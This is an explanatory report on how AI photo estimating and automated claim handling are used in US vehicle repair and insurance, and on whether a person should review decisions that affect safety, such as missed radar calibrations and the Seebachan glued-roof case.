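# Human review requirements for automated decisions in vehicle repair and insurance claims

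## How vehicle damage claims are decided and where software takes part

Under a human review requirement, a qualified person must make or approve a decision before it takes effect. Repairers, legislators and regulators have proposed such requirements for vehicle repair and insurance claims. Insurers and repair shops now use AI to judge damage from photographs, draft repair plans, value claims and recommend denials. Most of those decisions are only about money, but some affect whether a repaired car protects its occupants or an injured person gets treatment.

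The effect of a human review requirement depends on who makes the decisions now. In an ordinary motor claim, an estimator, usually at the repair shop, writes the repair estimate, an itemised list of parts, labour and operations with their prices. An assessor (usually called an appraiser in the US) checks it for the insurer, and an adjuster decides the claim. All three now use software in their work. The main American suppliers are CCC Intelligent Solutions, Mitchell and Solera. Many of the publicly available figures come from CCC and describe its own products.

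### From the crash report to the repair-or-write-off decision

For example, a four-year-old car runs into the back of a van at low speed. The front bumper cracks, but the car still drives. A radar for automatic braking sits behind the bumper.

After a driver reports a crash, the insurer chooses how to inspect the car before anything about the repair is settled. CCC (2023) described models that use the fields of this first report to recommend an inspection method, within parameters that the insurer sets. According to CCC's *Crash Course 2026* (2026), an annual report on the US claims that pass through its network, shops under contract to an insurer inspected 46.7% of repairable cars in 2025, insurers' own staff inspected 16.5%, and 26.4% of inspections relied on photos.

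The next step is triage, which separates repairable cars from write-offs ("total losses" in American usage), cars that would cost too much to repair relative to their value. The driver sends photos from a phone, or a tow operator takes them. CCC's First Look uses the photos to predict whether the car is repairable and where the main impact was. According to CCC's *Insurance Claims Management*, it then helps route the claim under the insurer's rules. Solera sells a similar tool that can also classify a car as needing more inspection. Insurers and shops both want the answer early. In BodyShop Business' *AI and Auto Body* (2024), Jack Rozint of Mitchell described shops stuck with towed wrecks in their yards while they wait for lien and title papers. CCC claims that early tow photos lead to about 40% more cars being identified as write-offs, but that figure doesn't show how many of those cars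 a shop could have repaired.

An adjuster decides whether to write off a car. If the insurer's rules allow it, however, the car can be sent to a salvage yard or repair shop based on the software's prediction, before an adjuster has opened the file. The insurer still has to value a write-off before paying for it. CCC's *Crash Course 2026* reports that write-offs made up 23.1% of claims in 2025, or 23.9% excluding claims under comprehensive cover (such as theft, hail and fire). It calls this level a new high and warns that drivers' reluctance to file small claims affects the ratio.

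### How photos become an estimate

If the car is repairable, software can draft a repair estimate from photos, using a model trained on past claims that pair pictures of damaged cars with records of the repairs. The software first checks that the new pictures are good enough to use. The model then locates the damage, identifies the damaged parts, and predicts whether a shop should repair or replace each part and how many hours the work will take. This output is generic, such as "front bumper cover, replace". The vehicle identification number identifies the exact version of the car, and an estimating database supplies the part and standard labour time for that version. *Supporting Appraisers with AI-Powered Estimating* (Wood, 2026), written by a CCC engineer, says that CCC's product also adds steps for removing and refitting parts and blending new paint into adjacent panels, applies the insurer's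 rules on where parts come from, and completes the whole process in seconds.

Each prediction can carry a confidence score, a number for how strongly the model favours that answer over the alternatives. For example, "replace" might score 0.95 for the cracked bumper and 0.6 for a shallow dent in the wing, because estimators have sometimes repaired such dents and sometimes replaced the wing. Only lines already in the draft have scores. If the photos show no sign of a bent radar bracket behind the bumper, the draft has no line for the bracket, so there is no low score for anyone to notice. Finding the omission would take a separate check, such as comparing the draft with the manufacturer repair procedure, the carmaker's published method for that repair.

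The insurer's rules then determine what happens to the draft. According to the research firm Celent, insurers using CCC's Estimate-STP product choose which claims are eligible, and software checks the finished estimate for anomalies and against the insurer's confidence thresholds. The insurer can then approve the estimate itself or have it approved automatically. For example, an insurer might automatically approve any draft under $2,000 for a driveable car if every line has a confidence score above 0.9, and send the rest to an appraiser.

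Straight-through processing means handling a claim from report to payment with no person reviewing it. The trade uses the term more loosely, and FF News defines it as claims that run mostly without manual intervention. A person still chooses the thresholds, but does so for a whole class of claims without seeing the individual car. A photo estimate is not always final. Mark Garrett of the survey firm J.D. Power told Jergler (2026), in *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?*, that claimants feel they went to unnecessary effort when they submit photos and still have to take the car to a shop for a final estimate.

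When a shop writes the first estimate, the insurer's software checks it. CollisionWeek's *CCC Launches Intelligent Reinspection to Help Auto Insurers Review Collision Repair Estimates* (2024) describes a tool that marks areas of a shop's estimate for a human reviewer and attaches reason codes drawn from the insurer's rules. CCC's systems contain 62,000 insurer audit rules, according to its *4Q25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

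Rozint said in 2024 that insurers once liked to review every estimate, but might now go line by line through only 10% of those from contracted shops. Software can screen all of them and flag the ones where a cheaper method most likely exists. Such a screen is designed to catch overspending, so it would probably pass an estimate that is too low because it leaves out a needed calibration.

### Dismantling, supplement, calibration and payment

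The shop then takes the car apart. If a technician removes the bumper and finds a bent bracket that no photo showed, the estimator writes a supplement, an addition to the approved estimate. A former adjuster and shop manager writing for CCC (2022) says that a preliminary estimate is not a repair plan, and that the repairer always has to justify the extra cost. In CCC's data, about 70% of repairable claims have a supplement, and supplements account for roughly 20 to 25% of repair costs. So a person inspects the damage on most cars that reach a shop, even if nobody reviewed the first estimate.

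The insurer has to agree to the supplement, and software often responds before an adjuster does. FenderBender's *The Automated Supplement Gap* describes automated reviews that flag, reduce or remove operations under the insurer's rules before anyone has looked closely at the repair. Commonly, a review marks a calibration as duplicative or unsupported because the estimate does not record why the calibration was needed in a form the software can read. Travis Johnston, who wrote the article, is a repairer who sells software for finding missing estimate lines, so he has an interest in the complaint, and he gives no count of how often this happens. The practice itself is not in doubt, since CollisionWeek's *CCC Reports Second Quarter Revenue of $285.9 Million* (2026) lists automated handling of change requests between shops and insurers among the AI tools now in daily use.

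After fitting the new bumper, a technician has to re-aim and check the radar behind it, which is a driver-assistance calibration. The technician sets up the equipment and a scan tool runs the routine, so the calibration requires a person whatever the insurer's software produced. The earlier decision about whether to include the calibration in the estimate is more consequential, because a badly aimed radar can make automatic braking unreliable.

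Calibrations appeared on 28.3% of repairable estimates in 2025, up from 21.8% the year before. The trade press often repeats these figures from *Crash Course 2026*, which gives them "for the year", but Carrier Management (2026), quoting CCC's analyst Kyle Krumlauf, says they are for the fourth quarters of 2025 and 2024. They count estimates that include a calibration line, and Johnston thinks the number of cars that needed a calibration is higher.

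Finally, the shop checks the repaired car and returns it, and the insurer pays, perhaps without ever seeing the car. Payment can be largely automatic. In Collision Repair Mag's *AI in Action*, a report on a 2026 industry webinar, Bill Brower of Solera lists claims payments among the steps that already use AI. James Spears of Tractable, whose image-analysis software Mitchell uses, told BodyShop Business in 2024 that a top-five US insurer had used Tractable's product to find claims matching an expected profile and pay them quickly.

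### Approving, monitoring and hearing appeals

People have one of three roles alongside the software at these steps, and the easiest way to tell which is to ask what happens if nobody acts.

If a person must approve each case, the draft sits in a queue until an appraiser completes it or signs it off. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the output takes effect only after a person has made or approved the decision. Requiring approval doesn't guarantee much scrutiny. Wood reports a sizable increase in the number of drafts that one insurer's appraisers approved without changes. This could mean better drafts, lighter checking or both, and Wood gives no figures that would show which.

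When a person monitors the software and can intervene, its output takes effect unless someone stops it. An insurer works this way if software screens every repair shop estimate and staff read only the ones it flags. Reviewers don't affect the unflagged estimates unless they choose to look at them, and they have limited time to do so.

If a person reviews only appeals, the software's decision stands until somebody objects. When an automated review removes a calibration charge, the shop can send the carmaker's procedure to an adjuster and dispute the decision. Appeals work for errors that someone notices and has a reason to contest. But if the shop forgot to calibrate, the insurer has no charge to question, and the driver has probably never heard of calibration.

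One product can serve more than one of these arrangements. CCC's estimating tool either sends its draft estimate to an appraiser or approves it automatically, depending on the insurer's rules. A regulator therefore can't tell from the product's name whether a person decided the claim.

### How widely insurers and shops use the software

No insurer or supplier seems to publish an industry-wide figure for how many claims go through with no review. The closest figure comes from CCC's chief executive, Githesh Ramamurthy, who said on the company's February 2026 earnings call that its AI products were used on a low single-digit to low double-digit percentage of claims processed, depending on the product. More than 125 insurers and 15,000 repairers were using some of them. Those percentages include products whose output a person then reviews, so the share of claims that CCC's AI handles with no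 review should be lower. Use is growing, though. By the second quarter of 2026, AI products brought in about 11% of CCC's revenue, and CollisionWeek put their growth at about 45% a year.

Autobody News' *Indiana Farmers Insurance Now Using AI-Powered Estimating from CCC* reported in 2023 that the 15 insurers with Estimate-STP represented 50% of US auto claims volume. This older, much larger figure includes every claim those insurers handle, by any method, so it doesn't show how many went through Estimate-STP. Decerto's *AI Claims Decisioning Framework 2026*, a software vendor's survey, found that 17 of 20 respondents still made claims decisions manually or with workflow software alone. That is consistent with a low figure, but the sample is very small.

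Some repair chains have adopted photo estimating more widely than insurers have. CCC (2026) reported in July that one large chain starts 98% of its repair estimates with Mobile Jumpstart, CCC's photo-estimating tool for shops. CCC did not name the chain, but the description matches Crash Champions, which has more than 650 shops. In November, CollisionWeek (2026) reported that Mitchell had opened its own photo-estimating tool to repairers and that Crash Champions was deploying it across its network. The 98% figure covers only how estimates begin, and an estimator may still complete every one.

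CCC (2026) claims that Mobile Jumpstart captures an average of 84% of the final repair bill in 70 seconds, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for the usual process. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, since someone still has to find the other 16%. Still, 84% looks respectable for a first draft. If supplements make up 20 to 25% of repair costs, first estimates of all kinds capture perhaps 75 to 80%, although this comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of cars.

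But 84% is a share of money, and operations that matter for safety can be cheap. In CCC's 2025 data, the average repair cost $4,818 and the average calibration fee was about $486. A draft that included everything on an average bill except the calibration would capture 90% of the total, which is above the tool's average, but would leave the radar unchecked. Omitting a diagnostic scan, at about $149, would lower the share by only three percentage points.

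Comparing the draft with the final bill can also hide missing safety operations. If the shop skipped a required radar calibration, a draft that omits it will still match the bill. Measuring how many safety operations the software includes would require taking a sample of damaged cars, listing the operations the manufacturer's repair procedures require for each one, and counting how many appear in the draft.

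## When a repair or claims decision affects physical safety

A decision is safety-affecting if an error in it could foreseeably raise someone's risk of physical injury, even if the error is unlikely. That person may be the policyholder, a passenger, a pedestrian or whoever buys the car next. For example, if an insurer leaves out the radar calibration after a bumper replacement, automatic braking may not work when the driver needs it. Setting the labour rate for the bumper too low is not safety-affecting, because the shop or the driver would only lose money.

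Without the word "foreseeably", the definition would cover almost every decision. According to the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Act No. 32 (2023) Study; Automobile Insurance; Labor Rates* (2025), body shop owners fear that low labour rates put young people off the trade. A shortage of technicians might eventually lead to worse repairs, but an adjuster who sets the labour rate for one bumper repair can't foresee an injury from that decision.

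Whether a parts decision affects safety depends on the part. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a crash-testing organisation funded by US insurers, separates cosmetic parts, such as bumper covers and door skins, from the structural parts that absorb crash energy and keep the cabin intact (*OEM vs. aftermarket parts and Honda Fit crash tests*, 2018). In its earlier tests, the source of the cosmetic parts made no difference to the results. So a rule to buy the cheapest part affects only cost when applied to a bumper cover, but it affects safety when applied to the reinforcement beam behind the cover. IIHS also found that some copied structural parts work as well as the originals, but the choice still affects safety because a bad copy could injure someone.

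### How a claims decision can lead to an injury

In a crash, the front of a car crumples to absorb energy, while a stiff cage around the seats limits how far anything pushes in on the occupants. A repair can weaken that cage, for instance if the shop joins panels by a method the carmaker never tested. Because the car can still look fully restored, the weakness may go unnoticed until the next crash.

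Damage can also go unrepaired because nobody found it. Taking the car apart usually exposes a bent bracket, but only if the car reaches a shop and the shop looks beyond the estimate. Among the insurers that Vermont's regulator questioned, the average share of claims assessed from photos or video rose from about 17% in 2018 to 29% in 2023. The regulator also surveyed repair shops, and 72% of respondents said insurers would not send an appraiser when the shop asked for one. However, only 25 of the 147 shops contacted replied, and shops with a grievance were probably more likely to reply.

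Estimates can also omit work on parts that look undamaged. After a collision, carmakers may require diagnostic scans, seat-belt inspections and calibration of the sensors in the seats. A shop manager in FenderBender's *Required vs. Recommended* says there is no universal checklist, and that a Honda and a Mercedes could need completely different inspections. An estimator who goes by what the last few cars needed, or a model trained on past estimates, could easily miss a required step.

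Sometimes the shop lists the operation and the insurer refuses to pay for it. The shop can then do the work for free, bill the driver or skip it, and only skipping it puts anyone at risk. According to aftermarket MATTERS's *Survey Results* (2025), nearly half of shops say the eight largest national insurers regularly pay them for seat belt inspections, twice the share in 2016. The rest may include shops that never bill for the inspection, so the survey doesn't show how often insurers refuse.

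Denying a medical claim can harm someone even when the decision doesn't concern the car. Suppose a driver with a neck injury needs a scan, and the insurer follows its software's recommendation to deny coverage. If the driver can't pay, the scan will be delayed, and an injury that doctors could have treated early may get worse.

### Seebachan v. John Eagle Collision Center

The repair at issue in this Texas lawsuit began as an ordinary hail claim. In 2012, the owner of a 2010 Honda Fit took it to John Eagle Collision Center, a Honda-certified body shop in Dallas, for a new roof. Honda's repair manual called for welding the steel roof in place, but the shop used an adhesive instead. *Plaintiffs' Complaint* (Tracy, Matthews and Counts, 2017) puts the number of specified welds at 104, while *Collision Center Glued on Roof Resulting in Car's Catastrophic Structural Failure* (Trial Magazine, 2018)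 puts it at 108. The insurer, State Farm, paid about $8,500 for the repair.

Matthew and Marcia Seebachan bought the car used in August 2013. Its CarFax history report listed no repairs, and they could not see the glue. That December, a Toyota pickup hydroplaned into their path on a highway. The Fit's roof came loose in the collision, and the car caught fire while Matthew's legs were trapped under the buckled floor. He had deep burns to his legs and feet and needed 13 operations. Marcia's injuries included a separation of the spine from the base of the skull, which is often fatal.

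The glue was discovered only because a lawyer handling the couple's insurance thought the wreck looked wrong and had it towed to Todd Tracy, a vehicle safety lawyer. Tracy first suspected Honda's engineering, according to Repairer Driven News' *In CIC appearance, Seebachans show ‘human impact’ of auto body repair decisions*.

At trial, the couple's experts described a chain of failures in which the glued roof separated, the cage around the seats collapsed, and the structure under the car gave way and punctured the fuel tank. They testified that with a welded roof, the Seebachans would probably have had only minor injuries. The shop replied that the roof was just a panel and that the adhesive was as strong as welding. In October 2017 the jury put 75% of the fault on the shop and 25% on the other driver, and awarded about $41.9 million. The shop's share was $31.5 million (FenderBender, *John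 Eagle Collision Owes $31.5M for Performing Improper Repairs*, 2017). But the two sides soon settled under a high/low agreement, which fixes a minimum and maximum payment whatever the jury decides, so the shop may have paid much less.

Whether State Farm influenced the choice of glue is less clear. Before the trial, the shop's director, Boyce Willis, testified that insurers dictate how the shop repairs cars. Asked how an insurer could override Honda's specifications, he answered, "By not paying the bill." But he also agreed that the shop chose the adhesive on its own, according to Repairer Driven News' *$1M body shop negligence case highlights fallacy of insurer resistance*, which quotes the testimony at length. Willis insisted that bonding was better than welding and said his supervisor had approved the adhesive. The *Plaintiffs’ Complaint*, which the couple filed against State Farm in October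 2017, alleges that the insurer dictated the use of adhesive. The quoted testimony describes general pressure from insurers and doesn't support that specific claim.

The couple had dropped earlier suits against State Farm that August because those suits would have delayed the trial against the shop, according to FenderBender's *Texas Lawsuit Against State Farm Could Be Resurrected at Later Date* (2017). In its answer to the new suit, quoted in FenderBender's *State Farm Denies Alleged Role in John Eagle Case* (2018), State Farm denied forcing the shop to use adhesive. Autobody News' *John Eagle Collision Center Faced Consequences for Not Following OEM Repair Procedures* reports that the parties settled in October 2018 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether State Farm had done so. Since 2019 the Collision Industry Conference, a quarterly meeting of the US repair trade, has kept an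 empty chair on its platform to represent car owners, partly because of what happened to the Seebachans.

The engineering evidence is disputed, despite the verdict. The couple's experts compared the crash to IIHS's 40 mph test, in which the 2009 Fit did well. IIHS replied that the real crash was probably much faster, damaged the full width of the car and drove it partly under the pickup. If so, the couple might have had serious injuries even if the roof had been welded.

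Tracy's firm and a Texas repairers' association then paid a laboratory to crash three more Fits: one unmodified, one with a glued roof and one with various aftermarket parts. Repairer Driven News' *Honda Fit videos show different airbag timing with incorrect repairs, non-OEM parts* reported that the driver's side-curtain airbag opened about 0.011 seconds later in the glued-roof car than in the unmodified one. But the car with aftermarket parts showed the same delay, so the glue may not have caused it. With only one car of each kind, the delay could also be due to chance. IIHS considered the differences between the three tests similar to those between repeated tests of identical cars, though it tabulated no measurements for the glued-roof car.

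Nobody used AI in this claim. People chose the repair method and paid for the work, so a rule that only required a person's approval would not have stopped it. An automated estimate could lead to the same outcome, in which the insurer pays, the car looks fine and the fault stays hidden until it hurts a stranger. A model trained on past claims might even learn from such a repair as a success, because the records would show a paid claim with no complaint. But the case doesn't show how often software proposes unsafe repairs, or whether it does so more often than estimators do.

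### The status of manufacturer repair procedures

The Seebachans won largely because the shop had departed from Honda's manual. Repairers and insurers disagree about how much authority these manuals have. According to Repairer Driven News, the major US repair trade groups and the training organisation I-CAR treat manufacturer repair procedures as the standard of care. At industry meetings in July 2017, representatives of State Farm and Allstate would not give them that status. Russ Hoffbauer of State Farm said the company didn't consider them "Gospel". Clint Marlow of Allstate objected that shops follow some procedures and not others, which makes it hard for an insurer to know which ones matter.

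Carmakers sometimes accept a cheaper method that a shop or insurer suggests. Aaron Schulenburg, who led a repairers' association, argued that the shop must follow the existing procedure until the carmaker changes it. That rule seems safer, because the carmaker has tested the design and the shop usually has not. The supervisor who approved the adhesive at John Eagle had never worked for a carmaker and had no engineering degree.

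Repair procedures aren't laws, though, and a shop accused of an unsafe repair doesn't always lose. Autobody News' *Jury Sides with Missouri Dealership Service Center in Collision Repair Cost Dispute* describes a customer who accused a repairer of cutting through a quarter panel, using unapproved recycled parts and leaving metal shavings in an airbag. The jury unanimously cleared the repairer, whose lawyer had pointed to the insurer's part in the estimate. For shops under contract to insurers, Vermont's regulator is considering barring insurers from interfering with necessary repair standards unless qualified people on both sides have a genuine technical disagreement.

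### How often repairs are unsafe

Nobody seems to have inspected a random sample of repaired cars, so the rate of unsafe repairs is unknown. The most alarming figures come from 26 post-repair inspections collected by a committee of the Collision Industry Conference. According to FenderBender's *Post-repair inspection study reveals 90% totaled, half with unrepaired structural damage* (2024), inspectors judged 90% of the cars to be write-offs, half had structural damage that the first shop had not repaired, and fewer than 30% had received any calibration.

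But Autobody News' *Poor-Quality Collision Repairs Cost Everyone, Study Finds* notes that in every case the owner had already found something wrong with the repair, so the sample is no guide to repairs in general. It also excludes neat repairs over bent frames, because the owners usually complained about paint or badly fitting panels. A car can also be a write-off without being dangerous.

California's Bureau of Automotive Repair inspected a much larger sample of 1,315 cars. FenderBender reported that 551 of them (42%) had discrepancies between the invoice and the parts or labour the shop had supplied. Insurance Journal (2002) gave a preliminary figure of 43%, with an average overcharge of $586. The inspections are more than 20 years old, and they measured billing, so a missing trim clip counted the same as a missing reinforcement.

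The evidence on driver-assistance features is newer. For *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* (2023), IIHS contacted more than 3,000 owners and surveyed the nearly 500 who had needed a repair to front crash prevention, blind-spot detection or a camera. About half reported problems with the feature after the repair, as did nearly three-quarters of those whose repair followed crash damage. *Consumer experiences with crash avoidance feature repairs* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) covers the three features separately, with 359, 317 and 348 owners. When a shop had calibrated a feature after damage, about half of the owners said problems persisted.

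The survey covers problems that owners noticed, some of which may be no worse than a nuisance warning. It might miss a radar that points slightly the wrong way without triggering a warning. Features that shops had calibrated gave more trouble than the others, and IIHS suspects that repairers are struggling with calibration. However, technicians sometimes calibrate a feature because it is already malfunctioning, so that group may include more of the difficult cases.

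In a survey designed by Alexandra Mueller, owners reported more problems after visits to independent repairers than to dealers, although both calibrated at similar rates. The difference could reflect training or equipment, but the survey didn't test repairers' competence. Mueller told Autobody News in *Survey Shows Need for Simplified Access to Recalibration Procedures for Collision Repairers* that the survey can't show exactly how widespread the problem is.

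Another approach is to compare how many cars need a calibration with how many have one on the estimate. Recamara, in *Calibration costs are reshaping auto physical damage claims*, takes both figures from Enlyte, Mitchell's parent company. In 2025, 34.7% of estimates included a calibration, up from 12.1% in 2022, while more than 60% of vehicles in "qualifying repairs" may need one. The 60% figure comes from unnamed industry data and covers only qualifying repairs, while the 34.7% covers all estimates, including some for cars that were never repaired. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't give the share of cars that miss a needed calibration.

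The need for calibration also depends on the make. *Calibration Update*, from the large repair chain Caliber, says that shops specialising in certain luxury makes may need to calibrate on 90% or more of their claims, while shops that mainly repair Fords may see few required calibrations until 2026 or 2027. The gap is probably real, but these figures are not enough to measure it.

Missed calibrations matter because they can disable features that prevent crashes. According to IIHS, automatic emergency braking cuts police-reported rear-end crashes by 50%, so a repair that disabled it completely would roughly double the car's risk of such a crash. A study by IIHS's affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), is mildly reassuring. It found that Subaru's and Honda's systems reduced insurance claims by about as much in cars more than five years old as in newer ones. If botched repairs were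 disabling these systems on a large scale, the benefit should shrink as cars age. But most owners in IIHS's survey had never needed these features repaired, so even a high failure rate among repaired cars might not show up in the average.

### Hard cases

Even a claim for a scratched bumper can involve a safety decision if there is a radar behind the bumper, because somebody has to decide whether the radar needs attention. IIHS notes that carmakers require calibration whenever a shop removes and refits a sensor, and Mandell (2026), in *Auto Physical Damage*, warns that even minor changes in body dimensions can affect these systems. In Autobody News' *Post-Repair Inspections*, a repairer describes a car with only minor front bumper damage whose passenger-seat sensor was out of calibration, which would have affected the airbag. The price of the paint is only a financial matter, but skipping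 the scan or calibration affects safety, even on a $600 repair. An insurer that automatically approves low-cost claims therefore can't assume they are harmless.

A cash settlement is harder to classify. Four of the insurers that Vermont's regulator questioned issue a cheque immediately after seeing photos if coverage and liability are clear. The regulator is concerned that an owner who doesn't repair the car may receive too little. There can also be a physical risk, because the owner may keep driving a car with damage that the photos missed. Pricing a bumper is still a purely financial decision. But if the insurer treats the car as safe to drive, the owner is likely to rely on that judgement, and no technician will take the car apart to check it. The photo assessment therefore matters more for safety than it would if the car were going to a shop.

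Writing a car off does not always remove the danger, because some written-off cars return to the road. California's Bureau of Automotive Repair warns that body panels on these cars can hide poor repairs. Ron Reichen, a repairer who helped present the 26 inspections, asked whether those cars had been crushed or were back in traffic. How much the insurer pays the owner is a financial decision, but deciding whether someone may rebuild the car affects safety. So does deciding to repair a car that is too badly bent to restore.

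A fraud flag delays payment while someone investigates, so its effect depends on what the payment is for. A mistaken flag on a finished paint job only makes the shop wait for its money. But if the claimant is waiting for medical treatment, or for brake repairs on a car they still drive to work, the delay could foreseeably injure someone. The software that raises the flag may have no data on whether the claimant is awaiting treatment or still driving the car. A workable rule would be to treat a flag as safety-affecting whenever it delays treatment or the repair of a car still in use.

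### Unsafe approvals

A law requiring a qualified person to review every denial would cover the refused neck scan and the rejected calibration charge, but not the Seebachans' roof repair, because State Farm paid for it.

The same would happen with the cracked bumper and the radar behind it. The software drafts an estimate that omits the radar calibration, the insurer approves every line, and the shop does exactly the work listed. Nobody has denied anything, but the driver gets the car back with a radar that may point the wrong way.

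People who receive a denial usually know about it and have a reason to appeal. An unsafe approval may go unchallenged because the insurer has a smaller bill, the shop has been paid and the driver has a car that looks fine. The person who gets hurt may have had no part in the claim, as with the Seebachans, who bought their Fit the year after the roof repair.

Extending the law to reduced payments would help only when the shop had asked for the missing operation, because an insurer can't reduce payment for a calibration the shop never listed. To catch that omission, the law would have to cover repair plans that the insurer accepts in full, and someone would have to compare each plan with the manufacturer's procedure for that car. This would require checking far more claims than under a rule that covers only denials, including many with nothing wrong.

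## The argument for requiring human judgement

The repair trade usually makes the case for human review in a sentence or two. In Autobody News' *AI Will Augment — Not Replace — Invaluable Role of ‘Human Intelligence’*, a report on a 2024 trade-show talk, Tim Ronak of the paint maker AkzoNobel says that a human appraiser can and should adjust an AI estimate when necessary. Few people would disagree, but the remark leaves open when an adjustment is necessary and whether the appraiser would get it right. A fuller version of the argument has four premises:

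1. The software lacks information that a person can obtain, such as damage that shows only after a technician takes the car apart.
2. The software's errors can cause serious harm that the customer cannot see.
3. A competent reviewer catches enough of those errors.
4. Someone must be answerable for the decision.

The conclusion is that a qualified person should decide.

### Damage that photos don't show

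No photo shows the bent radar bracket in the earlier example, so better image recognition would not add it to the draft estimate. Mark Fincher, a speaker in Collision Repair's *Webinar Coverage*, makes the same point about hidden damage in general.

But an appraiser who approves drafts at a desk works from the same photos and can't find the bracket either. Even inspecting the car in person may not help much. PropertyCasualty360 (2008) reported a Mitchell study of more than 864,000 estimates that staff had finished within 48 hours of starting. Estimates completed at the vehicle were not necessarily more accurate than those completed at the office. The study is old, but its result is plausible because someone who inspects a car in the owner's driveway doesn't normally take the bumper off.

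The missing information comes from dismantling the car, which a person has to do. But once the bumper is off, the technician can photograph the bracket and upload the picture, and software could then assess the damage from much the same evidence as the estimator has. On its own, the need for dismantling supports a rule that someone must inspect the dismantled car before the repair plan is final. The argument supports requiring human judgement only if people also interpret the evidence better than software does.

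### How accurately software assesses damage

The published tests mostly cover research and general-purpose models, and the products insurers buy may do better on ordinary claims. Fincher says the industry has trained its models on more than $1 trillion of claims data and hundreds of millions of images.

Naming the type of damage in a photo is easier for an AI model than locating it. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, after extra training on labelled photos of damaged cars, classified damage about as well as traditional image models. In *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment*, Hogale, Pai and Ravi (2026) tested a small model that named the damage type correctly 87.3% of the time but, when asked to locate the damage, marked reflections as damage and missed long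 scratches.

Hogale and colleagues then had a larger model write damage reports, 100 under each of three conditions, and counted a report as wrong if it described damage that human-checked outlines of the photo didn't support. The reports were wrong 92% of the time when the model had only the claimant's description, and 78% of the time when it had only the photo. Adding an outline of the damage and a written summary to the photo cut the figure to 31%, which is still far too high for unsupervised use. Both models were small, though, and they accept that bigger ones may locate damage better.

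Many researchers use CarDD, a public collection of 4,000 photos of damaged cars. One earlier model had an average precision (a score that rewards finding the damage and penalises false alarms) of 57.0% on the whole collection, but only 34.3% on scratches and 16.6% on cracks. *C-DiffDet+* (2025) lists the collection's six classes as dents, scratches, cracks, shattered glass, broken lamps and flat tyres. None of these covers a bent bracket or a badly aimed radar, so a model could get a perfect score on CarDD and still miss every safety problem behind the bumper.

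Software might instead infer hidden damage from the force of the crash. For *From Wrecks to Wisdom*, Valach, Diviš and Gruber (2026) trained a model on photos from 15,200 US crash investigations and tested it on another 1,150 cases. The model identified the side of the impact correctly in 92% of them, compared with 65% for always guessing the most common side. It was much less precise about severity, choosing the exact grade on a nine-grade scale of deformation depth in 54% of cases and coming within one grade in 86%.

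The model's estimates of how much a crash changed the car's forward speed were off by an average of 7.45 km/h. In a low-speed bump, that error could be as large as the speed change itself. The reference speeds were also reconstructions, and 38% of cases had none. Valach and colleagues don't offer the method as a replacement for crash reconstruction or for the car's event data recorder, which stores data from the moments around a crash.

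General-purpose models are also unreliable on some questions that people find easy. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 such questions, including one that asked them to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text.

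The 73% is a share of the errors, so it doesn't mean that models misread most pictures. The researchers also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, and none of its published examples involves a damaged car. The inconsistency still matters for claims, because an insurer that sees the software assess one cracked bumper correctly can't assume it will get the next one right. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

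Results like these go out of date quickly. In January 2025, *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025) reported that none of four general-purpose models could estimate repair costs from photos of crashed cars, partly because the prompt was restrictive. By November 2026, Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* described significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. A review requirement based only on poor image recognition might not stay justified for long. Hidden damage is a more durable reason for review, because a photo can't show a bracket behind a bumper cover, however well the model is trained.

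Claims decisions also depend on documents. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on 3,780 invented, text-only claim files, of which 1,265 concerned motor insurance. The models correctly decided whether to pay in 76% to 87% of the motor claims. Four claims experts were right 96.8% of the time on a sample that covered all types of insurance.

The gap was widest in judging what had happened and what caused it, where the models scored 70% to 76% and the experts scored 97.6%. However, the experts had the text of the rules, while the models had only the claim file. Several of the models were also small, fast versions. The comparison therefore probably overstates the experts' advantage, though some of it might remain under equal conditions.

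### Scans and sensors

Better equipment can supply some of what photos lack. I-CAR describes drive-through inspection systems that can use cameras and lasers to record the outer panels, undercarriage, wheel alignment and tyre wear. *CrashSplat* (2025) transfers damage marked on ordinary photos to a three-dimensional model of the car. Both give a fuller picture of surfaces that a camera can reach. A misaligned wheel may also indicate bent suspension, but neither method would show the bracket behind the bumper.

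A car's event data recorder can show how hard the impact was, and a diagnostic scan lists faults that the car's computers have detected, but both can miss a slightly misaimed radar. Together, these tools would leave fewer problems that only dismantling can reveal, and possibly none for a scratched door with no sensors nearby.

Suppliers see less need for human review. Max Ali of Tractable told Collision Repair in *AI ISN’T COMING FOR YOUR JOB* that software was already close to handling low- to medium-impact and cosmetic claims with little or no human input. Tractable sells such software, though, and a low-impact claim can still involve a safety decision.

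### How consistent human estimators are

Unreliable software can still be no worse than the human estimators who would replace it, because their estimates vary a great deal. Automotive Report's *Fully automated AI collision repair estimating emerging* describes a contest in which 16 estimators wrote up the same quarter-panel replacement and produced 16 different estimates, ranging from 130 to 400 lines. When people ask Jason Verlen of CCC whether the company's AI matches a human, he asks which of the 16 it should match. A column in FenderBender's *Principles of Estimating* calls consistency among estimators "near impossible".

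Adjusters also disagree with one another. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a colleague had several adjusters at an insurance company value identical claims. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between their payouts was 43%. Executives in various industries had expected experts to differ by about 10%.

These figures measure money and length, so they don't show how often people leave out a safety operation. Two estimators might list the same work in different detail, but a 130-line estimate and a 400-line estimate for the same panel are unlikely to always include the same scans and calibrations. People agree more when they have the same complete file and explicit rules. In *InsClaimBench*, the experts in each of two pairs gave the same answer about 91% of the time. This suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from working without a common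 checklist, which an employer could provide whether or not it uses AI.

The most useful test would be to give the same dismantled cars to software and to estimators, and count the safety operations each missed. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The existing evidence supports the claim that photos leave out important information, but it doesn't establish that a typical estimator interprets the full evidence better than good software.

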